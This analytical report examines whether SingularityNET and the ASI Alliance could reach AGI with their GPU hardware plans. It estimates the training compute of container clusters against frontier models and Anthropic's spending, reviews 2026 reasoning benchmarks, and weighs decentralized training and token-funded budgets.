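SingularityNET also planned to train large language models on the supercomputer, but the alliance's first was Fetch.ai's ASI-1 Mini, launched in February 2025. According to Finance Magnates' *Fetch.ai Unveils ASI-1 Mini, a Web3-Native AI Model*, the model runs on two GPUs, and Fetch.ai claimed an eightfold improvement in hardware efficiency over existing models.

That claim is about inference and doesn't establish how many GPUs Fetch.ai needed for training or how large the model is. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, two L40S cards could hold at most about 48 billion parameters, and two H200s about 141 billion. These limits are lower in practice because the GPUs need some memory for other data, but compressing the parameters would raise them.

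The Cryptonomist (2025) describes ASI-1 Mini as a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model contains many smaller networks and uses only a few of them for each token. AMD's Instella-MoE, for instance, uses 2.8 billion of its 16 billion parameters per token. This greatly reduces the arithmetic, but the GPUs must normally still hold the whole model in memory. The design makes low running costs plausible, but it doesn't confirm the eightfold figure.

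Coinspeaker emphasizes ASI-1 Mini's "mixture of models" and "mixture of agents." These terms usually mean that a system sends requests to several models or agents, or combines their answers. If ASI-1 Mini works this way, Fetch.ai may have assembled part of it from existing models, which would take far less computing power than training a large model from scratch. Searches found no parameter count, training data size or description of the training hardware, so it isn't possible to tell whether it did.

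Fetch.ai presented ASI-1 Mini as the first model in a family called ASI:Train, through which cryptocurrency users would be able to invest in, train and own AI models. More advanced models, called Cortex, were to follow. Searches found no account of an ASI:Train run that names the machines or their owners, and Fetch.ai's $100 million GPU budget of 2024 is not evidence that the training ran on its own chips.

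A later model, ASI:One, is just as hard to assess. BlockEden.xyz (2026), a blockchain company's blog, says the model supplies the alliance's "proprietary AI capabilities," although the alliance promotes open AI. The blog doesn't give the model's size or training hardware.

### Hyperon and the Swedish cluster

The Swedish cluster is unlikely to have trained ASI-1 Mini, which came out nine months before the companies reported that the cluster was running. It could have trained or run later models, but there is no public record of that either.

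There is also no public evidence that Hyperon has run on Singularity Compute's cluster. The company does not mention Hyperon in its December 2025 announcement of the cluster. In a DL News interview about Alpha 1, *SingularityNET CEO on the ASI Alliance and the future of decentralised AGI*, Goertzel said the Distributed Atomspace extends the graph "across clusters" but did not name one.

Hyperon could probably run on the Stockholm cluster, since the GPU servers also have CPUs and main memory. But its H200 and L40S chips are built for dense arithmetic, while Alpha 1 was fast only at sparse pattern matching. At that stage, Hyperon's developers could have done much of their work on a CPU server with plenty of memory.

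## Whether the plans were feasible

The $53 million could pay for a useful research machine, but not one that could match those of the largest AI companies. SingularityNET's route to AGI therefore depended on needing far less computing than those companies, which was harder to argue by late 2026 than in 2024. The plan to spread machines around the world made large training runs harder, and any part of the budget that depended on selling FET would shrink if the token's price fell.

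### What one container could compute

Ecoblox's container is the only part of the 2024 plan with a published speed. Data Center Dynamics reports that its advertised 380 petaflops (1 petaflop is 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second) come from up to 192 H100s. That works out to about 1.98 petaflops per chip, which is almost certainly a "sparse" figure. An H100 can skip half of its multiplications if half of the numbers are zeros in a fixed pattern, and Nvidia advertises this doubled speed. Ordinary training doesn't meet that condition, so about 190 petaflops is more realistic for the container.

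GPUs also spend part of any training run waiting for data or for each other. Suppose the container reached 40% of its top speed, a normal result for a well-run cluster, and trained one model for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

190 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 6 × 10²³ operations

That is roughly twice what OpenAI needed to train GPT-3 in 2020. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, and GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

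Later models used far more computing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Newer models may have used more, but developers rarely publish these numbers. Epoch AI labels its estimate for Claude Opus 4 "speculative" and the one for Gemini 1.0 Ultra "low-precision."

| Model | Estimated training computation (FLOP) | Time in one container of 192 H100s |
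|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ | About 7 weeks |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5 × 10²⁵ | About 20 years |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | About 60 years |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | About 200 years |

Running the container for longer wouldn't help much. Epoch AI gives economic reasons to think that training runs of more than about nine months are a poor choice. One is that a competitor who starts later, with better chips and methods, can finish first. Training compute for leading language models has also grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a machine of fixed size falls behind quickly.

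These estimates assume H100s, but SingularityNET's own container was to hold an unstated number of L40S cards. An L40S does this arithmetic at a little over a third of the speed of an H100, so 192 of them would perform about 2 × 10²³ operations in 90 days, less than training GPT-3 took. The container might hold more than 192, because each L40S draws less power than an H100.

At the San Diego center's cost per GPU, the whole $53 million budget would buy about 1,360 H100s, enough to fill seven containers. If they all trained one model for nine months, they would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. That is within the range of 1 to 4 × 10²⁵ that Epoch AI considers likely for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released a month before SingularityNET's announcement. But this calculation is very generous, because it leaves no money for containers, electricity, staff or failed attempts. All seven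 containers would also have to be on one fast network, but the plan was to place them around the world.

Housing the chips in containers was feasible in principle. DUG, another manufacturer, specifies a 40-foot container for more than 850 H100s, cooled by immersion in liquid. That container is twice as long as Ecoblox's and holds over four times as many chips.

The largest companies build much larger data centers. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data center in August 2024 was a Google site with the computing power of 80,000 H100s. By late May 2026, the largest was Meta's Prometheus, with the equivalent of 760,000. The 1,360 H100s would have been less than 2% of the Google site's computing power and less than 0.2% of Prometheus's.

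### The budget next to 2026 spending

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026, according to its stock market prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). At that rate, $53 million would cover about 21 hours of Anthropic's computing.

One of Anthropic's suppliers is Elon Musk's SpaceX. In May, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gave the price as $1.25 billion a month, so SingularityNET's budget would have paid for about a day and a quarter. The two companies have since enlarged the deal. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which it expects in December. At that price, SingularityNET's budget would pay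 for about half a day.

These comparisons are somewhat unfair to SingularityNET. Anthropic is paying rent, while a GPU that SingularityNET bought would keep working for years. In addition, much of Anthropic's computing serves paying customers instead of training new models.

The cost of a single training run is a better comparison. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates and puts the most expensive run at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4's in 2023. Those estimates include only a share of the hardware's price, based on how much of its useful life the run takes up. SingularityNET had to buy its hardware outright, and its entire budget was still smaller than the cost of one such run.

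### Could a different architecture make up the difference?

SingularityNET was not trying to build a model like Grok 4. Hyperon might never need 10²⁶ operations if it could learn a new task from a few examples or apply one explicit rule to a million cases.

Some evidence suggests that method can matter as much as size. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators didn't find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements that other companies had made.

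But those improvements took a lot of computing too. Transformer reports that the big companies use large amounts of it on experiments to find out which training methods work. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, considers such experiments essential before a company commits to a long training run. A small organization can have a better idea, but it can test fewer ideas and has less computing left to develop the one that works.

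To match Grok 4's run with 90 days in one H100 container, Hyperon would have to be about 800 times as efficient. That is far more than the "somewhat" lower needs Goertzel claimed, though he may have been cautious, and Hyperon might be much more efficient at some tasks than at others.

The container makes more sense as a research machine. Stanford trained PSI-32B on 192 H100s, the number that fits in Ecoblox's container, so a machine of this size can support serious work. SingularityNET could have used it to compare Hyperon with ordinary neural networks on small problems, then raised money for a larger machine if Hyperon did well. That would have been a sensible first step toward AGI, but Goertzel promised more. Al-Sibai quotes him in *New Supercomputer Network Going Live in September Could Usher In AGI* as saying that the supercomputer "in itself will be a breakthrough in the transition to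 AGI."

### Can models trained on big data reason?

In Al-Sibai's account, SingularityNET wanted its 2024 network to replace data-intensive computing with leaner systems that could reason independently. The premise is that learning from ever more data would not produce general reasoning, so a different kind of system was needed. If that is right, the large companies' spending matters less, because it goes to an approach that would not produce general reasoning.

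Large models have since become much better at reasoning. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that "AGI has arrived," and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought "we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared the model's results with the tests researchers have proposed for general intelligence. The society runs a conference series on AGI that Goertzel helped start, and it is not committed to the view that large neural networks are enough.

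The most relevant result is from ARC-AGI-3, which tests something close to the ability that data-trained models were supposed to lack. The model must explore unfamiliar environments, work out the goal and rules without being told, and plan its actions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. It needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels.

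Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but did less well on two tests of practical computer work, scoring 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. OpenAI also announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. It said that a stronger internal model had generated the proof and that Astra had formalized and verified it. AGI Society points out that the two systems' combined abilities should not all be credited to Astra.

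None of this settles whether Astra is an AGI. AGI Society notes that researchers have no generally accepted test, and that neither Huang nor Brockman gave a definition. ARC Prize warns that even a perfect score on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark would not be proof of AGI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of relying on neural networks alone, answered Huang by citing ten tasks he and Miles Brundage had proposed. They would count success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality.

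Goertzel could fairly reply that the 2026 results support part of his approach. Formalizing a proof means rewriting it in symbols that a program can check against fixed rules, so a neural network working with a proof checker is neural-symbolic in a broad sense. The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% also came from the software around the model, not from a larger network. But both results depended mainly on a large neural network, and the added parts were far simpler than Hyperon.

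The claim that networks trained on large amounts of data cannot reason about unfamiliar problems is therefore no longer credible. They may still lack something that an AGI needs and Hyperon could supply, but SingularityNET would need results from Hyperon on tests like these to support that narrower claim. The purchase did not depend entirely on SingularityNET's premise, because the company also intended to train conventional neural networks and language models on the hardware.

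### How much can these projects decentralize?

In *AI-Based Crypto Tokens* (2025), Mafrur, a finance researcher at Macquarie University in Australia, asks whether projects like those in the alliance are really decentralized or only appear to be. The paper compares the published designs of ten AI-related tokens, including FET, AGIX and Ocean Protocol's OCEAN. It covers each token's technical design and purpose, how its blockchain reaches agreement, and how the project hopes to make money. It includes no experiments on the networks themselves.

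His main finding is that the blockchain does very little of the AI work. SingularityNET's services run on external servers, while the blockchain helps customers find and pay for them. Fetch.ai's agents also run elsewhere and use the chain mainly to settle payments or confirm identities. Ocean Protocol stores its data off the chain and records who may use it.

This arrangement is practical, since blockchains are much too slow to run large models, but it creates the trust problem that 21Shares listed among its risk factors. A customer who pays for an answer from a large model can't easily tell whether the provider ran that model or a cheaper one. Checking may require running the whole computation again, which defeats the purpose of paying someone else. Projects can hold the payment until the work arrives or publish ratings of providers, but Mafrur says that neither guarantees a correct result.

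He is also skeptical about demand. He thinks SingularityNET and Ocean Protocol have made significant progress on infrastructure, but that many of their offerings differ little from what ordinary websites already provide. He calls usage "modest" but gives no transaction counts. The review dates from April 2025, before the Swedish cluster and ASI:Cloud, so it doesn't cover whether those attracted more customers.

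Mafrur does see benefits in blockchains, which can leave a record that anyone can audit, make a service harder to censor, and reward contributors. He also describes possible solutions to the trust problem. A provider could supply a mathematical proof that it ran a particular model, though this works only for small models so far. It could also run the model in a protected part of a chip that certifies what it ran, but the customer would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the server's owner.

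For SingularityNET's hardware, these difficulties would have become serious only in the later phases, when other people were supposed to own nodes.

### Training across distant sites

Mafrur argues that decentralized networks can't match large companies at training big models, because the networks' hardware is scattered and hard to coordinate. The main difficulty is the amount of data the machines have to exchange.

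In the usual method, each group of GPUs holds a copy of the model and trains on different data. After every step, the groups combine their corrections to keep the copies identical. With one two-byte correction per parameter, a model with 32 billion parameters has 64 gigabytes of corrections per step. A 400-gigabit link inside a data center can carry this in about 1.3 seconds, while an ordinary one-gigabit internet connection needs about eight and a half minutes. Over 100,000 steps, the slower connection would add more than a year and a half of waiting.

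Developers can reduce the traffic by compressing the corrections, or by letting each site train alone for many steps before they merge the copies. The copies diverge while training separately, which can make the merged model worse, so developers can't delay merging indefinitely.

Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across more than one site, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, so distance is not an absolute barrier. But companies of that size can pay for very fast connections between sites, and each of their clusters is large enough to do a lot of work between exchanges of data. Getting the same result from containers of about 200 GPUs with different owners and ordinary internet connections would be much harder.

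Blockchain researchers are working on a related method called federated learning, in which participants train a shared model without handing over their data. Mafrur describes one such system, FLCoin, in which a small committee handles the updates. In its developers' experiments, using a committee reduced communication, and performance stayed stable as they added participants. However, Mafrur considers federated learning in fully decentralized networks experimental.

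Inference is much easier to spread across sites than training. A request to a language model normally needs only the few GPUs that hold that model, so a container in Dubai and another in Stockholm could serve different customers without exchanging data. A network of scattered containers was therefore a realistic way to rent out inference, but not to train one very large model.

### Paying for hardware with tokens

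Neither SingularityNET nor Fetch.ai said whether its hardware budget depended on selling tokens. If it did, a fall in the price of FET would have meant selling more tokens to raise the same amount, which could have pushed the price down further. For example, raising $53 million takes 53 million tokens at $1 each, but 106 million at 50 cents.

An organization can protect itself against a fall in its token's price by selling the tokens before it orders the hardware. It then gives up any later rise in the price, and holders may take a large sale as a bad sign. If it keeps the tokens until the bills are due, its research budget depends on the price of its own cryptocurrency.

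News about AI can also move the price of AI tokens. Mafrur cites two studies of the weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Most of the tokens studied rose by more than the wider market would explain, with peak gains of over 41% within two weeks. ChatGPT did not run on these projects' networks, so buyers were apparently responding to general excitement about AI.

An announcement about a supercomputer could plausibly have a similar effect, which would benefit organizations that hold FET. That is a reason to check such announcements carefully, but it isn't evidence that SingularityNET or Fetch.ai made theirs to raise the price. The effect of the July 2024 announcement would also be hard to measure, because the token merger had begun three weeks earlier and could have moved the price too. Mafrur concludes only that some AI-token projects risk functioning mainly as objects of speculation.

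Conventional AI companies also take large financial risks. Anthropic has committed to spending between $542 billion and $567 billion on future computing and infrastructure, and Forlini warns that it might be unable to pay. Its finances are also partly circular, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft are at once its investors, suppliers, competitors and customers. The main difference is that Anthropic already earns a great deal from its computing, taking in $11.6 billion in a quarter when it spent $5.6 billion on computing.

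Singularity Compute's rental business is a much smaller attempt at the same thing. Income from customers who pay in stablecoins does not fall with the price of FET, so it is a steadier way to pay for GPUs than selling tokens.
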